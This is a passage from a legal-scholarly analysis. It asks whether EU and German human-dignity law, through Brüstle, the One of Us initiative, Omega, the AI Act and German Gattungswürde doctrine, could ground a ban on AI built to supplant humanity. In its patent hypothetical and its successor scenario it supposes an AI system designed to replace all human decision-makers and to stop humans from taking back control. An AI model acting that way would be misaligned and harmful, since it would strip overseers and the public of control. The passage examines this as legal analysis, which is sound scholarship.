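Opponents of embryo research tried to use *Brüstle* to win a wider prohibition through a European citizens' initiative, *One of Us*. Such an initiative lets citizens invite the European Commission to propose a law if they collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least a quarter of the member states. *One of Us* asked the EU to protect the dignity, life and integrity of every human being from conception, and to stop funding activities that involve destroying embryos, in research, development aid and public health.

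*The European Citizens' Initiative "One of Us"* (Parol, 2024) reports that the initiative collected 1,721,626 signatures and passed the national threshold in 18 member states. The Commission heard the organisers, but in May 2014 it declined to propose anything because it considered the existing rules on research funding sufficient. Those rules required projects to comply with national law and pass a scientific and ethical review. They barred the EU from funding the destruction of embryos to obtain stem cells, but allowed it to fund work on stem cells that others had obtained earlier.

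The organisers challenged the Commission in the General Court, the EU's lower court, which rejected their claim in *European Citizens' Initiative One of Us and others v Commission* (2018). The court held that the treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing laws and that an initiative cannot force it to use this power. The court reviewed the Commission's assessment only for manifest errors and found none in its decision to consider the dignity of embryos together with the needs of stem cell research, which might lead to treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes.

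The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019). The judges explained that a European citizens' initiative "invites" the Commission to act and that its value lies in starting a debate. Vogiatzis (2020) notes that courts can still review the Commission's response. The organisers therefore have a right to adequate reasons, but no right to have legislation adopted.

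The organisers also argued that it was inconsistent to deny patents on inventions that require the destruction of embryos while funding the same research. Advocate General Bobek (2019) replied in *Puppinck and Others v European Commission* that this argument went "far beyond the proper scope" of *Brüstle*. Excluding an invention from patents prevents someone from obtaining exclusive commercial rights, which is separate from banning or funding research. Both courts agreed that the organisers had misread the judgment. So the earlier destruction of embryos that defeated Brüstle's patent does not prevent the EU from funding research with the resulting cells.

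The organisers argued that the Commission had weighed dignity against medical progress, which the word "inviolable" should rule out. Bobek considered this argument ineffective because it attacked the wrong part of the General Court's reasoning. He added that the judges had taken no ethical position of their own and had only left the Commission's political discretion intact. The litigation therefore does not establish that other interests can outweigh dignity, or that embryos have it.

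A citizens' initiative against AI that would replace humanity would probably meet the same response. The Commission could cite the diseases that AI might help to cure, and the judges would look only for manifest errors. There are two differences, though.

Bobek had difficulty seeing what power the Commission had to propose a law on whether an embryo is a human being, and Parol reads the ruling as confirming that only member states may decide how to protect life before birth. This obstacle is much smaller for AI, on which the EU has already legislated. The Court of Justice also made an exception where EU law already obliges the Commission to propose a law. A defender of the prohibitive reading can argue that the duty to protect dignity in Article 1 is such an obligation, but would have to establish this independently, because signatures cannot create an obligation to propose a law.

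### Extending the reasoning to AI

Supporters of the prohibitive reading can cite *Brüstle*, in which the Court interpreted a text widely to protect human dignity. The judges excluded patents wherever dignity "could" be affected, and they would not let an applicant avoid the ban by careful wording. If a provision on AI contained an undefined term such as "harm to persons", a court might interpret it equally widely and include the loss of human control. However, a court needs a provision to interpret. In *Brüstle*, legislators had already banned patents on the use of embryos, and the Court decided only what counted as an embryo. EU law contains no comparable ban on AI that would supplant humanity.

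The rule about earlier destruction fits AI displacement poorly because it depends on a wrong that has already happened. In *Brüstle*, the destruction of an embryo made a later invention unpatentable, and a court can establish that a cell line came from a destroyed embryo. Any useful bar on displacement must apply during research and training, long before the harm, so a court would have to predict that a model will lead to displacement.

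Article 6(1) is a better basis for assessing future effects, because its test is what commercial exploitation of an invention *would* mean. Recital 38 also rules out patents on processes for making chimeras, although such processes wrong no existing person. Like the Charter's ban on reproductive cloning, this exclusion suggests that dignity can count against a technology before anyone has been wronged.

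Nuevo López argues that biotechnology affects dignity by putting human nature as a whole at the disposal of technology, not by threatening isolated individuals. Ernst Benda, a German jurist whom Nuevo López cites, observed that the law used to protect only the person directly affected, while biomedical techniques can influence the essence of the person and the fate of future generations. If this is the reason for the directive's limits, it could also apply to AI displacing humanity. But none of the Court's judgments adopts it, and the directive's recital 16 refers to "the dignity and integrity of the person".

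A recent European Patent Office (EPO) decision on chimeras takes the argument further than the Court has. The EPO is not an EU body and grants patents under a separate treaty, the European Patent Convention, to which all EU member states belong. But its boards of appeal interpret the relevant provisions in the light of Directive 98/44. According to the EPO's *Abstract on Article 053 EPC for the decision T1553/22 of 04.09.2024*, the University of Minnesota had applied for a patent on pigs with human cells, intended as a source of human blood and blood vessels.

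In *T 1553/22 (Human-pig chimeras/UNIVERSITY OF MINNESOTA)* (2024), the board refused the patent. It held that such an invention offends human dignity if one cannot rule out that human cells will enter the animal's brain or develop into its germ cells and produce a chimera with "human or human-like capabilities". IPKat's *Board of Appeal finds that human/pig chimeras are a risk to human dignity* (2025) explains that the claims were broad enough to include such cases.

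Several features of this decision favour the prohibitive reading. The board acted on the possibility that pigs could acquire human-like capabilities, without proof that any would. It gave no weight to medical benefits, as the patent firm HGF stresses in *The EPO Board of Appeal comments on the scope of the morality exclusion from patentability*. Just Patent Law (2025) reports that the board also noted that chimeras appear only in recital 38, not in the list in Article 6(2). This weakens the objection that judges apply only the specific bans that legislators have written. However, the board still relied on a written rule, the European Patent Convention's general exclusion for inventions contrary to public policy or morality.

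When the board referred to "human-like capabilities", it was concerned with human cells in an animal's brain or germ line. One plausible reason to object is that people would be breeding a creature with a partly human mind for its blood. AGI would have human-like capabilities by definition, but the same reasoning might protect an AI system with a human-like mind from exploitation by people, rather than protect humanity from the system.

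All these cases involve human biological material, such as genes, eggs, embryos or human cells in an animal. The Court has asked whether someone may treat that material as property or as a resource. AI systems contain no such material. Displacement would instead affect human beings by killing them, taking away their power or leaving them without successors, and the biotechnology cases contain no rule for any of these.

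### A patent on a system designed to replace humans

Suppose a company asks the EPO for a patent on an AI system that can run ministries, courts and large firms. In its application, the company states that it designed the system to replace all human decision-makers, and describes a mechanism that prevents them from taking back control. Suppose also that the invention is new, inventive and capable of industrial application.

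Directive 98/44 does not apply to an AI system, because the system is not a biotechnological invention. A patent examiner can instead refuse a patent under Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, which excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to public policy or morality. Its wording is almost the same as that of Article 6(1) of the directive, but it covers every field of technology. The examiner can apply it even if no AI law forbids the system, but a legal ban would not be enough by itself, because under Article 53(a) exploitation is not contrary to public policy merely because a law prohibits it.

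The examiner has to decide how serious the threat must be. Nuevo López thinks that authorities must interpret the exclusion narrowly, and cites a 1977 judgment in which the Court of Justice required a real and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The board in the chimera case rejected a narrow interpretation. A refusal seems likely on either approach, because human control of government is surely a fundamental interest of society and, according to the application, the system would end it.

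Real applications would rarely be so explicit. A company might claim a more efficient way to coordinate software agents, which could help run a warehouse but could also contribute to a loss of control. An invention that contributes to peaceful replacement might be an AI companion that remembers conversations better. Under *Brüstle*, an applicant could not avoid refusal by leaving the destruction of embryos out of the application, because the invention could not work without it. But neither the coordination method nor the companion requires displacing humans, so an examiner would have little reason to refuse a patent on either.

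Even if the EPO refuses the patent on the openly designed replacement system, its maker may still build it. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention but does not authorise anyone to use it, as recital 14 of the directive explains for biotechnology. Without a patent, the company can still train the system, keep the details secret and sell access to it, unless another law forbids this. Losing the patent may also do less harm than in biotechnology, because an AI company can keep its model on its own servers, where competitors cannot easily copy it. In biotechnology, Brüstle warned that the loss of a patent could endanger research and drive researchers out of Europe.

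Refusing the patent could create some pressure to ban the system. World trade rules allow states to refuse a patent on public-policy grounds if it is necessary to prevent the invention's commercial exploitation. A state that refuses the patent but lets the company sell the system apparently does not consider prevention necessary, which makes the refusal harder to justify. The state could resolve this inconsistency by banning the system, but also by granting the patent.

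In one respect, refusing the patent might even make displacement more likely. A patent would have let the company stop competitors from using the invention commercially in the countries covered, but now any competitor that learns how the system works can build it too.

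## The Omega judgment and national bans based on dignity

In the *Omega* judgment of 2004, the Court of Justice allowed a German city to ban a game on grounds of dignity because it simulated killing people, even though the game injured nobody and the ban restricted trade between member states. The ban went further than the loss of a patent, which still leaves a company free to sell its product.

### The laser game in Bonn

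The German company Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn in August 1994. Players fired laser devices that resembled sub-machine guns at sensors. Some residents had opposed the project before it opened, and the city's police authority had warned that it would prohibit any game of "playing at killing" people. Omega had replied that its customers fired only at fixed sensors. The authority then noticed that players also wore sensors on their jackets. In September it forbade Omega to let people fire at human targets in the laserdrome and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game that broke the order.

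The Omega judgment, reprinted in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, records that the authority used a general power to avert dangers to public order. The authority thought simulated killing trivialised violence and offended against fundamental values that prevailed in public opinion.

Omega lost in the lower courts and appealed to Germany's Federal Administrative Court, which agreed that the game was an affront to human dignity. The court said that a game can violate dignity either by degrading an opponent or by awakening or strengthening in the player an attitude that denies each person's right to be acknowledged and respected. It ruled that this game did only the second. It added that nobody can waive dignity for the sake of entertainment, so the players' consent made no difference.

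Omega's remaining argument rested on EU law. Its game came from Pulsar, a British company that lawfully marketed the same game in the United Kingdom, then a member state. The EU treaties guarantee the freedom to provide services across borders, and the ban prevented Pulsar from supplying a German customer. The Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether dignity could justify this restriction.

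### How the Court of Justice reasoned

The judges first had to establish that the ban restricted trade between states. Bonn objected that Omega had not yet signed its contract with Pulsar when the authority issued the ban. The judges replied that the ban applied to the future, so it could restrict later dealings between the two companies.

A member state may restrict services for reasons of public policy. The Court interprets this exception strictly, because otherwise each state could decide for itself how far its treaty obligations went. The exception requires "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". However, the judges accepted that the circumstances that justify it vary between countries and eras, so national authorities have some discretion.

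Dignity also had to be an interest that EU law recognises. According to *Opinion of Advocate General Stix-Hackl in Case C-36/02* (2004), the Court's press release, Christine Stix-Hackl warned that a conflict with a national constitution does not normally justify setting EU law aside, because EU law would then no longer apply uniformly. But she found that EU law itself protects dignity. The judges agreed that respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law. It did not matter that Germany also treats dignity as an independent fundamental right.

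The German court had also asked whether Germany could restrict such games only if all member states shared its view of them. In an earlier case about lotteries, the Court of Justice had mentioned moral considerations that led every member state to restrict gambling. The Court now explained that it had not meant to make a shared view a general condition for restrictions. A restriction can be necessary and proportionate even if another state protects the same interest differently.

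Finally, the judges found the ban proportionate: it did not go further than necessary, because Bonn had banned only the variant in which players fired at people. In its own summary, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-36/02* (2004), the Court wrote that "Community law does not preclude" the prohibition.

### A ban without a victim

The ban protected a public value, not players from one another. The players had all chosen to take part, and the German judges had found no degrading treatment of opponents. The authority could enforce the ban without waiting for an injured person to complain. The Court of Justice accepted that the affront to dignity was itself a sufficient threat, and cited no evidence that laser games make people more violent.

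*Omega* helps the prohibitive reading in the case of peaceful replacement, where everyone consents. Under the judgment, EU law can let a government restrict even a consensual activity on grounds of dignity, so consent alone does not settle whether replacement is lawful. Neagoe interprets the judgment as treating dignity as a collective form of autonomy, through which a society protects the moral values it considers essential.

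But the society in Neagoe's interpretation is the population of one member state, not humankind. The value at stake also concerned individuals, because the German judges feared that players would learn to deny *each person's* right to respect. A note in the Common Market Law Review, *Case C-36/02, Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH v. Oberbürgermeisterin der Bundesstadt Bonn* (2005), describes the case as one about protecting "the fundamental rights of individuals". So a ban can protect the dignity of individuals even when no individual has complained. *Omega* does not establish that humankind has a dignity of its own.

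Suppose Austria wants to forbid the development of AI systems meant to supplant humans. It could argue that such a system might succeed, but a court may ask for evidence to support that forecast. It could instead argue, as Bonn did of the laser game, that the activity itself is an affront to dignity, because a company that sets out to make humans obsolete treats them as dispensable. This argument needs no forecast, but it covers only developers who have that aim, and the danger may come mainly from companies that do not. A ban on all advanced AI would cover those companies too, but would be much harder to compare with Bonn's ban, which did not apply to other laser games.

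### How the AI Act displaces national bans

Austria would also face an obstacle that Bonn did not, because the EU has enacted common rules on AI in the AI Act. The judges in *Omega* tested the ban directly against the treaty and did not have to consider any common EU rules on laser games.

The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones (harmonisation) so that products and services can circulate freely. Once the EU has legislated in such an area, member states can no longer do so unless EU law allows it. Gill-Pedro's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as "both a floor and a ceiling" for providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them or put them into service. Member states may not require more of these companies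 than the Act does. According to recital 1, the Act prevents states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless it explicitly authorises this.

The limit comes from the treaty's division of powers and the Act's articles, and the recital is only evidence of how far the legislators wanted it to reach.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) concluded in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's original proposal would fully harmonise the marketing of *all* AI systems, and so displace national rules on it, although most of the proposal's duties concerned a much smaller group. They contrasted the proposal with an EU directive on tobacco. The Court of Justice had let states go further on tobacco packaging because the directive expressly harmonised only "certain aspects" of it, whereas the AI proposal had no such general wording.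 *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a Common Market Law Review article, likewise finds that the Act as adopted occupies almost the whole field of AI policy while regulating only a fraction of systems. Therefore, although the EU has no rule on AI that would supplant humanity, member states probably must let companies market such a system if it meets the Act's other requirements.

The legislators wrote into the Act the choices they wanted to leave to the states. Recital 37, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 37*, lets states choose not to authorise a particular police use of biometric identification. Gill-Pedro mentions another exception, in Article 2(11), for national laws that give workers better protection when employers use AI. A state might rely on it to limit how far employers replace workers with AI, but the purpose would be to protect those workers, not humankind.

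Gill-Pedro also argues that public authorities remain free not to use AI, even though a state must admit systems that comply with the Act. This freedom matters for the loss-of-control scenario because a government could keep humans in charge of its own decisions without banning any product. It could not use this freedom to keep AI from taking over private companies.

### The exceptions in Article 114

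Paragraphs 4 to 10 of Article 114 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) set out a separate procedure for states that want stricter rules. Much depends on whether the national rule is older than the EU's.

A state may ask to keep an existing rule for any of the reasons in Article 36 of the treaty, which include public morality, public policy and the protection of human life. Dignity could qualify as public policy, as it did in *Omega*. But a ban on supplanting humanity would have to be older than the AI Act. According to the Act's third recital (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 3*), some states had already explored national rules to make AI trustworthy and safe, but such a ban does not seem to have been among them.

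To introduce a *new* rule, a state needs new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment. It must also have a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the EU legislated. A state could not rely on public policy, the ground on which Bonn won, because it is not among the permitted grounds. A threat to all of humanity would also not be specific to one state.

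If a state applies anyway, the Commission normally has six months to decide, and if it does not answer, the rule counts as approved. The Commission checks whether the rule is a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. If it approves the rule, it must immediately examine whether to propose changing the EU legislation, so one state's exception could in principle lead to a rule for the whole Union.

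Paragraph 10 requires harmonising laws to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional measures for non-economic reasons. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is probably Article 79. Gill-Pedro explains that this article lets a national authority investigate a system that it thinks endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and order the system's withdrawal if it does not comply with the Act. He expects the Court of Justice to interpret this power strictly. The power might help against one dangerous product, but it cannot support a general ban, because the authority has to examine each system against the Act's existing requirements.

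### A ban on development alone

Austria could try to avoid this by banning only the development of such systems, not their marketing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system reaches the market or enters service. If the EU has not regulated that stage, it has not used its power there, and member states should still be able to legislate.

Recital 1 mentions restrictions on "development", which seems to rule this out, but a recital cannot override an article. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes this point and cites a list of Court of Justice cases. Recital 8 also helps Austria because it describes the rules as covering the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems, without mentioning development (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 8*).

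The argument is weakest for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and would probably matter most. The Act has separate rules for these models, and some apply before a model is on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows it will use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises the Commission's view that a provider's duties begin with pre-training, the first main phase of training. Pistillo adds that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for these models may continue development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A state that banned training such a model would replace this conditional permission with a prohibition. However, the Commission's interpretation is not binding,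 and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

Pistillo also argues that a company can put a system into service by using it internally. If so, the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer covers a laboratory that lets its unreleased AI run its research. A national ban would be safest if it covered only systems that nobody uses yet and that no company intends to market in the EU.

Even then, Austria would have to justify the ban under the treaty. A developer could complain that the ban restricts the freedom to provide services, and Austria could reply, as Bonn did, that it protects dignity as a matter of public policy. *Omega* would therefore help Austria where the AI Act does not apply. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that the Court increasingly expects states to justify such restrictions in terms of proportionality, fundamental rights and legal certainty. Austria would have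 particular trouble showing that its ban was suitable, because the developer could move to another member state, train the system there and sell it in Austria under the AI Act. Bonn did not have this problem, because its order only had to stop the game in Omega's laserdrome.

### Why *Omega* permits a ban but does not require one

The judges in *Omega* knew that the same game was lawful in Britain. They did not suggest that Britain was violating dignity, though they had not been asked to decide that. They held that member states may protect dignity in different ways. If the general principle of dignity had itself prohibited simulated killing, Britain would have needed a ban too, and the judges would have had little reason to discuss whether states must share Germany's view. A state that relies on *Omega* to ban AI displacement must therefore accept that other member states may allow it.

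A defender of the prohibitive reading could reply that states may reasonably disagree about a laser game but not about the end of humanity. They could also point out that the EU Charter, which the judges in *Omega* did not cite, became binding after the 2004 judgment. This is a fair reply, but any duty to ban displacement would then have to come from Article 1 of the Charter. *Omega* adds only that a government that chooses to act may give dignity as its reason.

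Now that the AI Act has displaced most national rules, this permission is probably most useful to the EU's own legislators. The judges based it on the duty of both the Community, as the EU then was, and its member states to respect fundamental rights, so the same reasoning can support an EU-wide ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators already extended the Act's list of prohibited practices from eight to ten in July 2026, and the two new bans apply from 2 December. A government that wants to outlaw AI meant to supplant humans would do better to press for an eleventh EU prohibition than to pass a national ban.

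## Dignity of the human species in German constitutional law

Bonn's ban on the laser game drew on a German doctrine of dignity that is older and more detailed than anything in EU law. In 1992 Germany's constitutional court wrote that human dignity includes "the dignity of human beings as a species", an idea German lawyers call *Gattungswürde*. This statement comes closer to the prohibitive reading than the EU Charter does. If humankind itself has dignity, replacing it with AI could violate that dignity even if the AI treated every living person well.

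### The object formula

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. In *Menschenwürde*, Durner describes the article as a reaction to National Socialist rule. Parliament can amend most of the constitution, but it cannot give up this principle.

The article does not define dignity, so German courts usually ask what violates it. In 1956 the law professor Günter Dürig proposed a test that became known as the *object formula*. Under this test, degrading "the concrete human being" to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates dignity. In the constitutional court's version, the state must not turn a person into a mere object or fundamentally call into question their standing as a subject. Durner's list of typical violations includes slavery, torture, brainwashing and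 secret medical manipulation.

The object formula rarely decides a hard case by itself. Höfling's 2001 report for a parliamentary inquiry into modern medicine, *Verfassungsrechtliche Aspekte der Verfügung über menschliche Embryonen und „humanbiologisches Material“*, quotes the court's warning that such formulas only indicate where to look for violations. Höfling, a law professor in Cologne, considers the word "object" too broad. He also finds fault with the related idea of using people as means, which he considers too narrow because it misses cruelty for its own sake.

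### The order on *The Evil Dead*

The sentence about the species comes from a dispute over the horror film *The Evil Dead*. In the film, five people staying in a forest cabin play a tape of incantations. All but one of them turn into murderous creatures, and those who are still human fight back, at one point with an axe.

After a Munich judgment of 1985, the authorities confiscated the film under section 131 of the Criminal Code. This section made it a crime to distribute certain depictions of cruel violence against humans, including those presenting the cruelty "in a manner which violates human dignity". The distributor kept cutting the film until a committee of the industry's rating body found it acceptable for adults. But public prosecutors also received the cassette and asked for its confiscation, and two Munich courts agreed in 1989. One of them held that violence against zombies counts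 as violence against humans if the zombies seem to behave like humans, because otherwise film-makers could evade the ban by portraying the victims as possessed.

The distributor then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose judges watched the film and reversed both decisions in the *Order of the First Senate of 20 October 1992*. They held that "human" in the criminal statute has its biological meaning and that courts may not stretch it to cover imaginary humanoid beings. Legislators who wanted to punish films about violence against zombies had to write that into the law. The judges also found that the confiscation amounted to censorship, because the distributor was still seeking a rating and had not yet decided whether to release the film.

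The statute's phrase "in a manner which violates human dignity" is vague for a criminal law, so the judges read it narrowly to make it possible for courts to apply. On their reading, it covers depictions that aim to create or strengthen in viewers an attitude that denies the respect due to every human being. Crude violence for its own sake is not enough. The Munich courts had not shown that the film encouraged anyone to approve of the horror, and the judges thought viewers would probably side with the characters who were still human, or find the whole thing grotesque.

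### Humankind or each human being

The official English translation of the key sentence seems to attribute dignity to the species. The German original, which Durner reproduces, is more ambiguous because it refers to "die Würde des Menschen als Gattungswesen", literally the dignity of the human being as a species-being. *Gattungswesen*, a term used by Feuerbach and Marx, describes an individual as a member of the species. Read literally, the sentence still attributes dignity to the human being and gives membership of humankind as the reason.

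The next sentence of the order supports this interpretation. The judges wrote that "[e]very person possesses human dignity", whatever their characteristics, accomplishments or social status, and even if their physical or mental state prevents them from acting sensibly. They probably contrasted the species with the individual to separate the worth that comes with being human from the esteem that a particular person might earn or lose. Nothing in the passage concerns the survival of humankind or its place in the world.

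A defender of the prohibitive reading can answer that the opposing reading makes the sentence about the species redundant, since the next sentence already gives dignity to everyone. The sentence also helped the judges explain how a film with fictional victims can violate dignity. They concluded that it can do so without affecting any specific person. German dignity law therefore does not always require a victim, as the laser game case later confirmed.

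Some scholars, including Dürig, have understood Article 1(1) as an objective principle and not as a right that individuals can claim. This reading also helps the defender, because the state could breach such a principle even when nobody is in a position to complain. Durner reports that most scholars reject this reading.

However, the Federal Constitutional Court's reason for not requiring a victim amounts to protecting individuals before their dignity is violated. The Court reasoned that films denying the respect due to all human beings are likely to brutalise their viewers and reduce their respect for others, which makes actual violations more likely.

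The court also left the sentence out of a later judgment, quoted by Durner, on whether parents can claim the cost of raising a child as damages. That judgment repeats much of the 1992 passage but moves directly from the object formula to the statement that dignity belongs to every human being. The omission suggests that the judges did not consider the sentence essential, though they did not reject it.

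### Bans on biotechnology without a victim

Before the court considered the question, *Menschenwürde als Verfassungsbegriff* (Geddert-Steinacher, 1990) had a section on whether humankind is a holder of dignity or an object that dignity protects. Biotechnology had made the question practical. In the same year, the German parliament passed the Embryo Protection Act, which makes it a crime to alter the human germ line (the cells that pass genes to descendants), clone human embryos, or create chimeras and human-animal hybrids. The Act also forbids using an embryo for any purpose other than its own preservation.

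If embryos have rights, the ban on using them clearly protects them, but it is harder to say whom the other bans protect, such as the EU Charter's ban on reproductive cloning. The Nationaler Ethikrat, then Germany's national ethics council, devoted a section of its opinion on cloning to whether the procedure violates the clone's own dignity.

In *Instrumentalisierung und Menschenwürde*, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that having the same genes as somebody else does not by itself infringe any of a clone's rights, and that people who make a clone do not necessarily use it as a means. He sees a similar problem with the claim that crossing humans with apes would violate human dignity. People who make this claim are evidently not thinking of the scientist's dignity or the hybrid's, so he concludes that they must mean the dignity of the species. He presents this as an account of how people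 use the word "dignity", and does not find their position convincing.

Jürgen Habermas gave the concern for the species a more ambitious basis in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), without relying on rights of the species. He worried that people whose parents had designed their genes might no longer see their lives as fully their own, or themselves as the equals of those who designed them. He argued that a morality of free and equal persons depends on this self-understanding, which he called a matter of *species ethics*, so all humans have a stake in preserving it. The damage would reach the whole moral community, but it would begin between particular parents and the children they designed.

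Höfling based his strict conclusions about embryo research on the embryo's own rights. He argued that an embryo has a right to life and dignity from fertilisation at the latest, so creating embryos to use them up in research violates their dignity and legislators must forbid it. He found no comparable duty to ban egg donation, or to ban every genetic test on embryos before implantation.

Höfling also held that egg and sperm cells have no constitutional protection of their own and cannot derive it from the dignity of a future child. On this view, generations that are never conceived have no dignity for a company to violate, which weakens the case against peaceful replacement.

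His report also discusses a gap in the Embryo Protection Act, which defines an embryo as a *fertilised* egg. Cloning by transplanting a cell nucleus involves no fertilisation. Höfling doubted that the Act's bans covered such cloning, because the Basic Law requires criminal offences to be clearly defined. The same rule had protected the film's distributor from the Munich courts' broad interpretation of "human". A prosecutor could not avoid this rule by appealing to the dignity of the species, so Germany could punish someone for building AI successors only if a statute described that offence.

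### Whether dignity can be weighed

Dignity can forbid displacement regardless of the benefits only if dignity is absolute. German lawyers agreed for decades that it is, and most still do, but the debate about embryos strained that agreement. In 2003, Matthias Herdegen wrote a new chapter on dignity for a leading commentary on the Basic Law, replacing the one by Dürig that had been there since 1958. Herdegen accepted that every human being has a claim to dignity, but thought the kind and degree of protection could depend on the circumstances. An embryo's protection could then grow as the embryo developed.

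Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former judge of the constitutional court, attacked this view in one of the essays that Böckenförde and Will (2004), in *Angriff auf Artikel 1 GG*, devoted to the dispute. If the degree of protection varies, he argued, dignity itself becomes negotiable, even if lawyers continue to call it inviolable. Böckenförde accepted that new challenges can change what dignity requires in practice. But he insisted on a fixed core, which is that each human being exists for their own sake. Without it, dignity would resemble "public order" in police law, whose content follows prevailing social opinion. (Bonn's police had used exactly that concept against the laser game.)

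Neither Herdegen's position nor Böckenförde's is enough to support the prohibitive reading. If a court extended Herdegen's reasoning beyond embryos, it could weigh humanity's interest in not being displaced against the diseases that advanced AI might cure. Böckenförde rules out such weighing, but the core he defends concerns individuals. He extends dignity back to conception because respect for a person has to cover that person's whole life, so his argument does not depend on the species.

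It may be impossible to protect human dignity both absolutely and broadly. Peter Lerche, whom Böckenförde discusses, proposed in 1985 to keep the protection absolute by limiting it to cases on which people agree almost as a matter of course. He doubted that important areas of human genetics passed this test. Höfling held that dignity can have either unconditional force or great practical relevance, but not both.

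An AI system that kills everyone would easily meet Lerche's test. Peaceful replacement probably would not, since some people would regard it as a loss and others as their own free choice. A court might still recognise a dignity of the species that covers peaceful replacement, but the court would then have good reason to weigh that dignity against other interests.

### Dreier's and Birnbacher's objections

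Horst Dreier, a professor of legal philosophy in Würzburg, complained in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2001) that people were invoking dignity for almost everything. One man went through three courts because the authorities' computers printed the "ö" in his name as "oe". Another case concerned vouchers for cheap butter that bore the recipient's name. Dreier partly blamed the object formula, because people are constantly treated as objects in some sense in politics and everyday life. The constitutional court has conceded that people are often mere objects of social developments and even of the law, and that this alone does not violate their dignity.

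The courts rejected such trivial claims, but Dreier worried more about the claims they accepted. German courts had banned certain public performances as violations of dignity even though the performers took part voluntarily and did not feel degraded. In such cases, dignity stops protecting people's choices and becomes a duty that others impose on them. Dreier also criticised the belief that dignity can provide clear answers about epochal developments in society, technology and science.

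He did not mention the dignity of the species, but his objection applies to it more strongly. A performer can say that a show does not degrade them, even if a judge overrules them, but nobody can speak for humankind, so judges alone would decide what offends its dignity. Friedhelm Hufen, another law professor whom Böckenförde quotes, feared that dignity as an abstract principle could work against people when opponents of research and medicine use it to block such work. A patient waiting for a treatment that only advanced AI can discover would have reason to share that fear.

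Geddert-Steinacher had already explained in 1990 why activists appeal to dignity. Ordinary constitutional rights mostly limit what legislators may do, whereas a violation of dignity cannot be justified by weighing dignity against other interests. People who want to show that the state must set a limit therefore claim dignity for their cause, which turns a political question into one for the constitutional court. Her examples included disputes over nuclear, computer and genetic technology.

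Birnbacher criticises the dignity of the species more directly. He distinguishes it from the strong dignity of born human beings, a set of rights that nothing may outweigh, and from the weaker dignity of embryos and corpses, which other interests can sometimes override. He considers the dignity of the species much weaker than that of born humans, and thinks it comes down to a rule of purity against blurring the boundary between humans and other animals. He compares the motive for this rule with the one behind racist bans on mixed marriages. He also finds it unclear what is dignified about the natural way of reproducing, which humans share with many other species.

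People do not apply the rule consistently either. Doctors test human sperm on hamster eggs, and scientists put the human growth hormone gene into mice, but few critics say these practices compromise human dignity. Birnbacher thinks the rule serves a fairly minor need, to keep a clear picture of what a human being is. He adds that only individuals can have moral rights, and that people may have duties *concerning* humankind but do not owe them *to* humankind.

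Defenders can reasonably reply that the law protects corpses, which have no rights either, so a duty can exist without a rights-holder. A concept can also be vague at the edges without being empty. The constitutional court said in its judgment on life imprisonment, which Durner quotes, that any view of what dignity requires rests on present knowledge and cannot claim timeless validity. New technologies can therefore lead to new kinds of violation. Höfling also describes dignity as a last line of defence against grave harms that no other right covers, and humanity's replacement without a victim might be such a harm.

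The objection that dignity is used against individuals is weaker for some bans than for others. A ban on developing AI successors would mainly burden the companies that want to build them. Unlike a ban on a voluntary performance, it would not tell people how to live. A ban on AI companions that people love and want to keep would be much more intrusive.

These replies show that legislators can reasonably act for the sake of humankind, but do not establish that Article 1 requires it. Hasso Hofmann's theory, which Böckenförde also discusses, illustrates the difference by treating dignity as a mutual promise by the members of a political community to recognise each other as free and equal. Embryos are not parties to this promise, but the living can choose to take on duties for the embryos' benefit. They could do the same for the continuation of humankind, but until they do, the promise covers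 only the members of the community.

### A successor that treats everyone well

Suppose a company builds AI systems meant to inherit the world. The systems look after everyone alive, keep their promises and obey the law. People have fewer and fewer children, and after three centuries the last human dies in comfort. It is doubtful that anyone in this scenario has violated human dignity under German law.

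Dürig's formula condemns treating a *concrete* human being as a "replaceable quantity". The company considers humans replaceable, but it degrades no concrete human being, so the formula does not cover its conduct. If making people replaceable in their roles were enough to violate dignity, every employer who buys a machine to do a worker's job would violate it.

The 1992 order offers a better argument, because it condemns spreading an attitude that denies people respect. A company that advertised its systems by calling humans worthless might come close to doing that. But the judges wanted evidence that the film encouraged viewers to approve of cruelty, and a court would presumably want similar evidence here. A company could also build the same systems without expressing contempt for humans.

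The dignity of the species, as Birnbacher describes it, is a poor fit for the displacement of humanity by AI. It forbids mixing humans with something else, and a purely digital successor could replace every human without blurring the boundary between humans and machines. A brain implant that merges a person with a computer would violate this rule far more, although it might help humans keep up with AI.

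Birnbacher also notes that superior robots could not have human dignity, as people now use the term, because they do not belong to the human species. On that usage, no one would have human dignity after the last human died. But a rule that protects every human being does not by itself require that humanity continue to exist.

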